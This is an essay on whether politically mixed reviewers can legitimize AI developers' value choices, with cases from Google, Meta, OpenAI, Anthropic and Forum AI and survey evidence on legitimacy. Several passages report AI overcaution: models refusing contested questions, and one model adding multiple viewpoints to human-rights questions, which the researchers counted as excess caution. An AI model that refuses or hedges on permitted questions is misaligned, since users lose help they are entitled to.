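# Ideologically diverse reviewers as a way to legitimize AI value choices

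## What makes an AI developer's value choices legitimate?

The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have to decide how those models respond to questions about contested moral and political matters. Many of these decisions are value choices, meaning choices about a model's behavior that facts alone do not settle. A few private firms make them for a very large and divided public, and no electorate chose the firms to do so. One proposal for making these choices more legitimate is to bring in reviewers from across the political spectrum. A reviewer here is anyone outside the core design team who judges a model's rules or answers, whether an expert, an adviser, a paid annotator or a member of the public. Whether such reviewers help depends on what would make a developer's value choices legitimate.

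### One prompt, three kinds of answer

A model asked whether abortion should be legal can refuse to answer, argue for one side, or present both. *Should abortion be legal?*, a poll of six models by the AI vendor Opper, found all three responses. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 argued for legal abortion, Gemini 3.1 Pro set out the arguments on each side, and Sonar Pro objected to taking a position. The poll shows the range of responses, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use because it also forced every model to vote, and all six voted "yes".

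Arguing one side of the abortion debate is plainly a value choice. Medical facts are relevant, but no fact determines how much the moral status of a fetus should weigh against a woman's authority over her own body.

A model that refuses to answer is still making a value choice. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that a refusal can do harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights, and that a model which refuses only one side's requests is biased overall. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one and that deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy are "epistemic cowardice". It also asks for balanced perspectives and for wariness about promoting the model's own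 views. These instructions conflict on abortion, and somebody has to decide which takes priority. Anthropic also observes that, because so many people send similar messages, a decision about how to respond works more like a policy than like a single reply.

The remaining option is to present both sides, which many people would call neutral. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on 20 contested issues, including this exact question about abortion, and had them rate AI answers without knowing which model had written them. Some answers argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Averaged over all issues, the two-sided answers lost less than 10% in approval compared with an answer that took the rater's own side, but on abortion, conservative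 approval fell by 26%. Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to raters who disapproved of including the other side at all. Someone who regards abortion as killing would see treating the question as open as an important concession.

A developer that wants two-sided answers must also decide which questions have two sides. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked leading models political questions for The Washington Post. Only Google's Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

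### Where the choices enter a model

Developers write down some of their value choices. Anthropic has a constitution, and OpenAI has the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as its formal framework for model behaviour. Such documents can be used directly in training. In constitutional AI, a language model, instead of a human, ranks possible answers according to written principles.

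Human ratings are a second route for values to enter a model. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Annotators rank possible answers to a prompt. Where several people have judged the same answer, the developer combines their rankings. Engineers use the results to build a reward model, a program that scores any possible answer. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Values come in through the choice of annotators, the wording of their instructions and the rule for combining their judgments. If most of the annotators found the pro-life paragraph in an abortion answer offensive, the finished model would tend to leave it out, even though no one had written a rule telling it to.

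Evaluations also shape a model's values, because the developer writes the test questions, decides what counts as a good answer and tunes the model until it scores well. Fortune (2025) reported on one such standard, Anthropic's framework for "political even-handedness", under which Claude should treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Equal depth is a substantive standard, and a critic could reasonably prefer a different one. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) also counts guardrails and the choice of model among the organizational decisions that together determine a model's values.

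A developer can't avoid value choices by leaving the model alone, because a model that has only learned to predict text has already absorbed the leanings of its data. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared a model before and after alignment training, the stage at which developers shape its behaviour. It found that the model favoured shareholders over other stakeholders before the training, and customers and employees after it.

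Outsiders can observe the political results of a developer's value choices. In the tests by Stray and colleagues, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.72 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schaul found that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same test. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect normal use. The objection has some force, since Schaul limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present both sides. Gemini looked almost perfectly even when Schaul counted arguments, yet another version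 leaned liberal when Stray and colleagues asked people which answers they approved of. The different versions and answer lengths may explain part of this discrepancy, but part of it is surely that counting arguments and measuring approval rely on different ideas of evenness.

### Why neutrality does not settle the matter

In July 2025 the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is not achievable. If they are right, developers have to choose which values their AI reflects, which raises the question of who authorized those choices.

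Part of their argument is philosophical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. Doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. The rest of the argument is technical. People with biases produce and select the data that models learn from. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give slanted answers in particular cases.

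The difficulty of verifying neutrality is one of the weaker points, since it shows only that we could not be sure we had achieved it. Fisher and colleagues also allow that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the justification for a rule does not depend on one view of the good life being superior. Still, the argument gives enough reason to doubt that a developer could find the neutral answer to the abortion prompt by trying harder.

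They recommend approximating neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it can be a matter of degree. They describe eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling an answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: responding in the same way to every user, mirroring each user's own leanings, and publishing the system's biases. The last is to have many models with different biases on the market. They judge each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none does well on all five. Refusal, for example, is safe, clear and fair, but it gives the user little help and little control. Presenting all reasonable views is useful and fair but sacrifices some safety and clarity.

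So choosing an approximation is another value choice. To score existing models in their own experiment, the researchers first had to decide which technique each type of question deserved, and they acknowledge that those decisions were subjective. They decided that questions drawn from the UN Declaration of Human Rights needed no balancing, so when Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them, they counted this as excess caution. Someone who thinks the right to social security is still politically disputed would have considered several viewpoints appropriate there. Stray and colleagues propose a different target, maximum equal approval, which is the answer that opposed sides approve of equally and as highly as possible, but choosing that target also requires a value judgment.

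### Being accepted and having the right

If no answer is free of values, the question becomes who has the right to choose one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes alignment, the technical work of getting a model to pursue the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns "by what right" someone sets those objectives. The public could reject a company's claim to set them even if its model behaves admirably. Abiri's precedent is social media, which gave far more people a way to publish but still led to a long dispute over why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech.

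"Legitimacy" has two meanings, though. Perceived legitimacy, the kind Abiri defines, is people's belief that a body has the right to decide, even when they dislike its decision. A body has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right by some defensible standard, whatever people believe. Either kind can exist without the other. A developer might win wide trust with a panel that it ignores in private, and a fair and powerful panel might never persuade a suspicious public. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but somebody has to defend a standard to establish normative legitimacy.

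Abiri doubts that companies can legitimize their power by themselves. They can publish rules, give reasons and appoint outside reviewers, which may make their use of power less arbitrary but does not explain why they should have it. Abiri therefore wants rules to be set in institutions that a political community already recognizes, with reasons that ordinary people can follow and a real chance to challenge decisions. But if legitimacy depends on public recognition, a private panel that the public came to recognize would be legitimate. The claim that private procedure cannot confer authority would then be a prediction, which could turn out false. For the claim to hold regardless of what people come to believe, it needs a normative premise, such as that authority over the public requires the public's consent.

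### Participation, procedure and results

Scholars of the European Union have argued for decades over what such premises might be, because the EU also makes rules for people who feel distant from it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens taking part, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve problems for them. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

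For the abortion prompt, input legitimacy would mean that the people affected by the model's answers have some say in the policy behind them. Throughput legitimacy would mean that the developer publishes the policy, explains it, hears objections and is accountable to someone for the outcome. Output legitimacy would mean that the answers are good. A company with a good product will naturally defend itself by pointing to its results, which may be enough for a question about drug doses but is a much weaker defence on abortion, where people disagree about what a good answer would be.

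Schmidt argues that strong participation can make up for mediocre results, and that good results can make up for weak participation. A good process won't persuade the public to overlook bad policy or minimal participation, but a biased or corrupt process discredits both the results and the participation. Schmidt bases this on observation of the EU, not on experiments, so it may not hold everywhere.

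If it does hold for AI, how we classify a panel of reviewers matters a good deal. Schmidt treats consultation with organized interests inside the policy process as throughput, and distinguishes it from participation, in which citizens press demands on their representatives. A dozen advisers whom a company has invited look much more like consultation, even if they come from different political camps. On that reading, a politically mixed panel, meaning a group chosen so that opposed political positions are present, can protect a developer against the charge of a rigged process but cannot stand in for the public.

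### What reviewers are for

Coyne's analysis distinguishes three roles for annotators, and it extends fairly easily to other reviewers. The first role is extension, where annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The second is evidence, where they tell the designers something the designers did not know, such as a fact or what a community believes. The third is authority, where they decide on behalf of the public, and their verdict gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not it convinces anyone.

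Each role calls for a different set-up.

| Role | Whom to choose | A typical question | How to check the work | May the developer overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with other reviewers | Yes, freely |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this claim true? | Look for agreement among reviewers | Only for a good reason to think them mistaken |
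| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this answer offensive? | Disagreement is no sign of error, so neither test fits | Only for a good reason to think them mistaken |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the model be able to give this answer? | Neither test fits here either | Not merely because it disagrees |

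OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening is sensible if the aim is to copy the researchers, but it would be absurd in a body meant to represent the public. Coyne concludes that extension and authority cannot be combined, because selecting people for agreement and overruling them when they disagree destroys the independence that authority needs.

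Coyne recommends giving the community authority over how AI handles political controversy, because reasonable people go on disagreeing, no independent standard settles the matter, and leaving it to a few designers risks elitism. On the other side, companies have property rights in their products and an interest in how those products speak, and designers who keep the decisions also keep the blame. Coyne gives these considerations some weight, especially on matters of style, but holds that decisions with a large effect on the community call for its binding input.

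In this account, authority requires that the reviewers be a random or representative selection of the population and that the developer consent to be bound by them. Reviewers handpicked by a company fail the first condition, however well it picks them. A panel with as many conservatives as progressives is diverse, but it does not represent a population in which many people belong to neither camp.

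We accept the authority of judges and regulators, who are also hand-picked, but that authority usually comes, directly or indirectly, from an elected government. A private developer can pass on only its rights over its own product. If it bound itself to obey a hand-picked panel, the panel would have real power over the model, but the public would have no more reason than before to regard the panel as its representative.

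That leaves providing evidence as the honest role for most hand-picked reviewers. But Coyne rules out treating reviewers' judgments as evidence where there is no standard for them to be right or wrong about. A conservative theologian, for example, cannot supply evidence that settles whether abortion should be legal. The solution is to break the task up, as Coyne advises for annotation generally. A well-chosen reviewer can be right or wrong about whether the pro-life paragraph states the argument as its defenders would, whether a term such as "fetus" or "unborn child" signals allegiance, and whether conservatives will distrust the answer. Someone else then decides what the model should do.

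Problems arise when a developer's actual role differs from the one it describes. Suppose it announces that outside reviewers decide, but it chooses them for their agreeableness and overrules them at will. Responsibility for the answers then seems to pass to the reviewers, although the developer has kept nearly all of it. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

### The case for a politically mixed panel

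None of this makes hand-picked reviewers pointless, and the best case for mixing their politics does not need them to have authority.

Designers who share an outlook will find certain phrases neutral because everyone around them does. In the study by Stray and colleagues, one participant complained that Claude's answer on birthright citizenship described the opposing view as "deeply difficult to defend". A reviewer who held that view would very likely have caught the phrase before release. A panel meant to catch such phrases does not have to mirror the population. As Coyne notes, a wide range of standpoints helps in finding harms, and one attentive opponent may be more useful than a large sample of people who mostly agree. A standing panel can also review a model again after each update, which would be hard to ask of a citizens' assembly.

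A mixed panel also gives opponents of a policy a voice while the policy can still change. A pro-life user who dislikes a chatbot's answer about abortion can complain or switch to another chatbot, but a panelist who shares that user's convictions can argue with the people who write the rules and make them give reasons. This is valuable even when the panelist doesn't change the policy, as long as the argument could have succeeded.

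Finally, people may find the decisions easier to accept. Abiri draws on procedural justice research, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, in which people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority explains itself, appears neutral and lets them be heard. Answers acceptable to both sides also seem to exist. For each of their 20 issues, including abortion, Stray and colleagues found at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with each side. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on an earlier survey of 10,000 Americans, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. However, participants in the Stray study rated answers without knowing who had reviewed them, so separate evidence is needed to show that people will accept an answer they dislike because a politically mixed panel approved it.

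## How have politically mixed reviewers been used on AI so far?

AI developers have rarely used politically mixed reviewers, and when they did, they kept the final decision for themselves. The best-known early attempt ended before the reviewers met.

### Google's advisory council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders it had picked to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Five were academics, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. Kent Walker, the Google executive who announced the council, said it would meet four times that year and Google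 would publish a summary of the discussions. The council had no power to stop a product.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. Defenders of the appointment had said it added diversity of thought. The petitioners answered that Google was endorsing views that would hurt people already at risk from biased AI. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat on the council. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google told Vox it was ending the council.

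The council's failure shows how much the choice of members can matter. It is not evidence about the quality of politically mixed advice, because the council never reviewed anything. The petitioners' objection was reasonable because someone who opposes legal protections for a group may be a poor judge of harm to that group. But Heritage was close to the center of Republican politics, and a council that could not include its president would have struggled to claim it was open to conservatives. Google had made the problem worse by introducing James simply as a public policy expert. A narrower job, such as telling Google how conservatives would read a proposed rule, might have been easier to defend than a general seat on what the press called an ethics board.

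### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

Meta gained a conservative adviser when it settled a defamation lawsuit in August 2025. Robby Starbuck, an activist who had pressed large companies to drop their diversity programs, had sued in April because Meta's chatbot falsely linked Starbuck to the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that Starbuck would advise Meta on political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, Starbuck and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Meta had made great progress on accuracy and bias since they started talking. They offered no measurements and did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders cannot tell what Starbuck gets to see, whether Meta pays for the advice, or whether the advice has changed any of the chatbot's answers.

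A single activist is not a politically mixed panel, though an outspoken conservative might at best add to the mix of views inside a company whose staff mostly see things differently. There was a gap for such a person to look into, since conservatives approved of the default answers of Meta's Llama less than liberals did in tests by Stray and colleagues. But the lawsuit was about a false statement of fact. Being the victim of such an error helps a person describe it, but it is an odd qualification for judging how a chatbot should discuss abortion or immigration. Meta also had a legal reason to satisfy this adviser that it did not have with other conservatives.

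### Tests that developers run on themselves

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias that used AI models as the main graders. By then, the White House had demanded neutral AI from its contractors. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that technology companies were changing their policies in response to Republican complaints even before that order.

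For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics from party platforms and cultural disputes. The questions on each topic ranged from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. Those on immigration included a condemnation of racist militarization of the border, a neutral question about the border's purpose, and a reference to an invasion. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scored ChatGPT's answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The scores were based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

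The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal prompts drew more bias than angry conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any political bias. This estimate offers limited reassurance because it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask slanted political questions.

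OpenAI guided the scoring with reference answers it wrote to illustrate its Model Spec, so the test measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's own idea of objectivity. Critics on the left or the right might reject that idea, but OpenAI doesn't describe any stage at which outsiders could object to it.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead used 1,350 pairs of opposed requests on 150 topics. For example, a model might have to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and, separately, for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well, so a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal.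 The models did less well at acknowledging the other side's arguments within an answer. Opus 4.1 did so most often, at 46%, though a user who wants a persuasive essay may not mind if those arguments are left out.

Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers to check whether a Claude model was favoring other Claude models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, and they differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

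Human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85% agreement. Anthropic takes this to show that models are more consistent than people. They are, but consistency is weak evidence of fairness, because models trained on much the same text may well have the same blind spots. If a liberal and a conservative disagree about whether two answers are equally good, their disagreement is useful information about the answers, which a politically mixed panel would provide. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone could rerun the test with such a panel.

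### Who runs and pays for Forum AI

Forum AI, which Campbell Brown and Robbie Goldfarb launched in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt so far to have politically mixed reviewers judge what chatbots say. Brown was a television news anchor and then head of news partnerships at Meta, where Goldfarb had worked on AI safety. She complained to Bloomberg that AI companies are "grading their own homework", in an article that The Star republished as *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

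Forum AI selects the more than 500 experts in its network. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) named the former Democratic Treasury secretary Larry Summers, the former Republican House speaker Kevin McCarthy, the historian Niall Ferguson, the CNN anchor Fareed Zakaria and the journalist Salena Zito. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* added the conservative commentator Scott Jennings and the former Colombian president Iván Duque, among others. A conference profile, HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, also lists President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and the cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger. Forum AI's institutional partners include the Carnegie Endowment and the conservative Hudson and Manhattan Institutes.

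Forum AI's panel is politically mixed, but the firm does not promise equal numbers on each side. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* calls bipartisan representation important but "not an end in and of itself". The firm prefers people who can set aside their own commitments and state an opponent's case fairly, and it worries that balancing the numbers gets in the way of finding them. It also wants a mix of professions. On a disputed military strike, for example, a former official can interpret what governments are signaling, while an investigative reporter is better at telling a firsthand account from a rumor that many outlets have repeated.

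Forum AI is almost certainly a for-profit company, although Broadband Breakfast's *AI Testing Nonprofit Flags Reliability Gaps Amid Push for National Standards* (2025) called it a nonprofit. It raised $3 million from investors, led by the venture firm Lerer Hippeau, and some of its experts own equity in it, which a nonprofit cannot offer. Axios reports that other experts are paid, and that some take part because they want chatbots to cite them.

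Forum AI charges its customers a monthly fee. HumanX describes these customers as AI labs, enterprises and government contractors that have to meet new requirements on bias and accuracy, so the federal rules on "unbiased" AI are good for Forum AI's business.

### How Forum AI turns experts into automated judges

Blinken and McCarthy cannot read millions of chatbot answers or be on call whenever news breaks. Forum AI therefore trains AI judges to reach the verdicts its experts would have reached, as it explains in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*.

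Forum AI starts by gathering political questions from online sources, so that the test resembles what people really ask. According to its paper *Expert-in-the-Loop*, the firm also sorts news into levels, from a broad field such as geopolitics, through global conflicts and the war in Ukraine, down to single stories. It found that an expert's judgments about bias carry over fairly well across a whole area such as global conflicts, but that experts have to judge separately for each conflict which facts are important enough to include. Knowing this lets the firm save its experts' time for the questions that need it.

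Staff then interview the experts at length about what makes a good answer to a hard political question. They also ask how each expert would critique a chatbot's answer, including its evidence, its range of sources and whether its confidence matches the facts. The staff use these interviews to write grading criteria.

Next, the experts apply the criteria to real chatbot answers while Forum AI's staff watch. This tests interrater reliability, the degree to which different people using the same criteria reach the same verdict. When the experts disagree, the staff rewrite the criteria and repeat the test until the results are consistent and the experts recognize them as their own conclusions.

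Forum AI then calibrates its AI judges on the experts' verdicts and reasoning, and keeps adjusting them until their grades closely match the experts'. The firm accepts that the judges will capture only the "central tendency" of expert opinion. It sends the hardest cases to a panel of bipartisan experts and to its own leadership, but doesn't explain which of them decides if they disagree.

The repeated rewriting of the criteria is the weak point for anyone interested in political diversity. Clearer wording helps when experts disagree because a criterion is vague, but new wording can hide the disagreement when its cause is a difference in values. Suppose a Republican expert thinks a fair answer about voter ID laws must mention public confidence in elections, and a Democratic expert thinks it must mention eligible voters who lack ID. Both could accept the criterion "covers the main arguments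 on each side" and still disagree about which arguments are the main ones. Whoever applies the criterion, human or AI, would have to decide.

### What Forum AI has found

In May 2026 Forum AI published its first large set of results, *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts. About 30% of the answers contained a factual error. The error rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Almost a quarter of all answers failed on neutrality. Among those failures, ChatGPT leaned left about 16 times as often as right. The ratio was 13 to 1 for Claude and 5 to 1 for Gemini, while Grok leaned right 4 times as often as left.

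In one pair of prompts, the first stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and the second that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both, and Grok took the conservative side both times. Claude and Gemini met the judges' standard by engaging with each claim without endorsing it.

Claude and Grok can lean clearly in Forum AI's test after scoring around 95% in Anthropic's because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic checked whether a model helps a liberal and a conservative equally well when each asks for something. A model could do that perfectly and still lean left when someone asks an open question about the news. Forum AI's ratios also describe only the answers that failed, so a model with 14 slanted answers, 13 of them to the left, has the same ratio as a model with 1,400 slanted answers, 1,300 of them to the left. In addition, the developers had released new versions in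 the months between the tests.

The result that made headlines was that 90% of answers about the midterm elections were flawed, meaning they contained a factual error, leaned clearly to one side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg reports that nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error, so more than half of all the answers must have failed only because of slant or sources. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on the judges' sense of neutrality and the rule about state media.

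### How far to trust the judges

Forum AI describes the answers as "expert-judged", but AI judges graded them. The evidence that these judges can stand in for experts is a single published figure, 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. Anthropic observed 85% agreement between human graders, so the figure is respectable as a measure of consistency.

The 86% agreement is weaker evidence about neutrality. If the experts would have failed about a quarter of the answers for neutrality, a judge that passed every answer would agree with them about 75% of the time. Agreement on neutrality alone could be higher or lower than 86%, because the figure combines neutrality with accuracy and sourcing. It also doesn't show how often the Republican and Democratic experts agreed with each other, which is the most interesting number for a politically mixed panel. Without that number, readers can't tell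 whether both sides shared the consensus view or whether it averaged opposed opinions.

There has been little outside scrutiny so far. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, and the other three developers did not comment. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter that repeated the 90% figure, discloses that its author is one of Forum AI's experts. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that experts from Stanford and the University of Washington worked with Forum AI on its white paper, but for criticism it turns to the chatbots themselves, mostly as a joke. One ChatGPT reply did include a fair objection, that the benchmark may reward answers that resemble good professional journalism, which is not quite the same as rewarding the truth. A panel full of former officials and well-known journalists could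 easily have that bias, even if it is balanced between the parties.

### Can Forum AI be independent of its customers?

Forum AI argues that reviewers must be separate from both the companies they judge and the government. Andrew Hall, the Stanford researcher whose survey work came up earlier, advises the firm and makes this case in its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. He argues that developers have their own commercial and ideological biases, and that a government ruling on individual answers would be practicing the kind of information control the First Amendment exists to prevent. This is a convincing argument for having some third party, but it is harder to accept that Forum AI already fills that role.

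Forum AI makes money, or hopes to, from the companies it evaluates. It also offers AI developers data for training their models and for retrieval, which is text a chatbot can look up when it answers. Its founders write in the firm's launch statement that when they find gaps across several AI systems, their experts fill them with original content. This creates a conflict of interest, because the firm sells fixes for the problems it finds. Accounting had a similar problem, and since 2002 US law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

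The conflict of interest could distort the results in either direction. A firm has a reason to go easy on a developer it wants to keep as a customer, and a reason to make faults look serious if it wants new customers. Forum AI's investors also include a venture fund belonging to Perplexity, whose AI search engine competes with the four chatbots in NewsBench but was not tested. The omission may be innocent, since Forum AI set out to test some of the most widely used chatbots, but an auditor that wanted to avoid suspicion would have declined the investment.

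None of this shows that the results are wrong. In the firm's favor, it published harsh findings about four of its most obvious potential customers. It also argues that its experts won't bend to pressure because they would be risking reputations they spent decades building. That risk probably deters crude corruption, but it is less effective against small biases in grading. NewsBench reports the verdicts of AI judges, not named experts, so nobody will blame McCarthy or Zakaria if a judge is too lenient about one side's arguments.

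If Forum AI named its paying customers and published its experts' verdicts broken down by party, outsiders could check whether customers get better grades and whether experts from the two parties agree.

### Outside advice on the written rules

All these reviewers judge, or were meant to judge, a company's existing products and policies. Reviewers could have more influence over value choices by commenting on a constitution or Model Spec while it is still a draft.

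Anthropic's constitution thanks "external reviewers" in its acknowledgements but does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether they came from different political camps or what their feedback changed. The company has since discussed Claude's character with outside thinkers, and it writes that it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigor. In one session, scholars who work on neuroscience and the formation of character discussed how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. Neither the range of academic fields and moral traditions in these conversations nor Anthropic's aim for Claude to draw on conservative and progressive views shows that conservatives and progressives have reviewed the constitution.

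Both companies have also asked the general public. Anthropic ran an experiment in which the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed the document in some places where they differed. OpenAI decided which differences to act on. Surveys like these may reach people of all political views, but the participants do not argue with the authors or with each other, as panel members could.

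### Which role the reviewers had

Coyne's three roles, extension, evidence and authority, help to show how little power any of these reviewers had.

| Reviewers | Who chose them | Power over the developer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council (2019) | Google | Advice only, and it never met | Evidence, in intention |
| Robby Starbuck at Meta (2025) | Meta and Starbuck, in a legal settlement | Advice; the terms are private | Evidence |
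| AI graders at OpenAI and Anthropic (2025) | The developers | None | Extension |
| Forum AI's experts (2025 onward) | Forum AI | None, though developers may buy its data | Evidence |
| External reviewers of Anthropic's constitution (2026) | Not disclosed | Advice | Evidence |

The AI graders are the clearest case of reviewers extending the developer's views. They apply its criteria to more answers than its staff could read, filling the role that annotators had in OpenAI's early work. Using them is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the result for an independent opinion.

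Forum AI is harder to classify because it has two layers. Its AI judges extend the views of its experts, and the experts' views then reach the developer as evidence. "Evidence" describes part of this work well. For example, Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, but the approved average was about 22%. An expert who pointed this out was giving the developer a fact.

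The description fits less well when experts decide what counts as a good answer to a contested question. Whether a chatbot should take no side on voter ID laws or say that one side has the better argument is a value choice, and a former cabinet secretary has no special knowledge that settles it. Forum AI compares the discipline it expects of its experts to a federal judge's. But the experts lack a judge's public mandate, and no developer has agreed to obey them, so a developer that trains its model on their verdicts is still making the value choice itself.

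## Do people accept decisions they dislike when the panel is politically mixed?

Making a panel politically mixed is supposed to help experts without a public mandate win public acceptance, and the evidence suggests that it helps somewhat. Most of this evidence is about social media companies, whose decisions on what users may post resemble an AI developer's decisions on what a chatbot may say. When Americans imagine a decision they disagree with, they accept it more readily from a politically balanced panel of ordinary people than from a few random users of the platform. But the panel's size and competence matter about as much as its balance, and people accept decisions from a representative sample of the public just as readily.

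### Why disagreement is the test

Suppose a panel approves a two-sided answer about abortion. A pro-life user who dislikes the answer may well ask what gave the panel the right to decide, while a user who likes it has little reason to ask. Perceived legitimacy therefore matters most among people who dislike the outcome, and researchers should measure it in that group. The political scientist James Gibson calls this the objection precondition. He considers an institution legitimate if people still accept it as the proper body to decide after it has decided against them.

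*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bush v. Gore, in which the US Supreme Court settled the disputed presidential election of 2000. Compliance was swift, and the court's public standing did not measurably fall. The court had what political scientists call diffuse support, meaning good will toward an institution that doesn't depend on liking any particular decision. A panel that a technology company set up last year has no such support, so acceptance of its decisions has to depend more on its membership and procedure.

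### What political balance adds

In July and August 2023, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues ran a survey experiment, reported in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025). They asked 3,000 Americans to rate bodies that might decide whether a social media post deserves the label "harmfully misleading". Each participant rated 20 of these "juries" and was told to suppose that each had made a decision the participant disagreed with.

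The researchers described nine kinds of decision-maker. Three were expert panels, made up of professional fact-checkers, journalists, or specialists in the post's subject, such as health professionals for a medical claim. Three were lay panels, made up of platform users, a nationally representative sample, or a politically balanced group. The other three were an algorithm, the head of the company and a coin flip. Expert panels always had 3 members. Lay panels had 3, 30 or 3,000, and their members either had or had not passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Members of both kinds of panel either discussed the posts or judged them separately. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them estimate the effect of each one.

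Participants rated each body on five statements, including that it could be trusted and that it should be the authority making such decisions. Each body's score is the average of the five answers, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Specialists who judged separately scored 4.17.

| Who decides | Members and procedure | Rating compared with 4.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | 3, with discussion | +0.16 |
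| Representative laypeople | 30, with test and discussion | +0.04 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 30, with test and discussion | −0.02 |
| Fact-checkers | 3, no discussion | −0.04 |
| Journalists | 3, no discussion | −0.45 |
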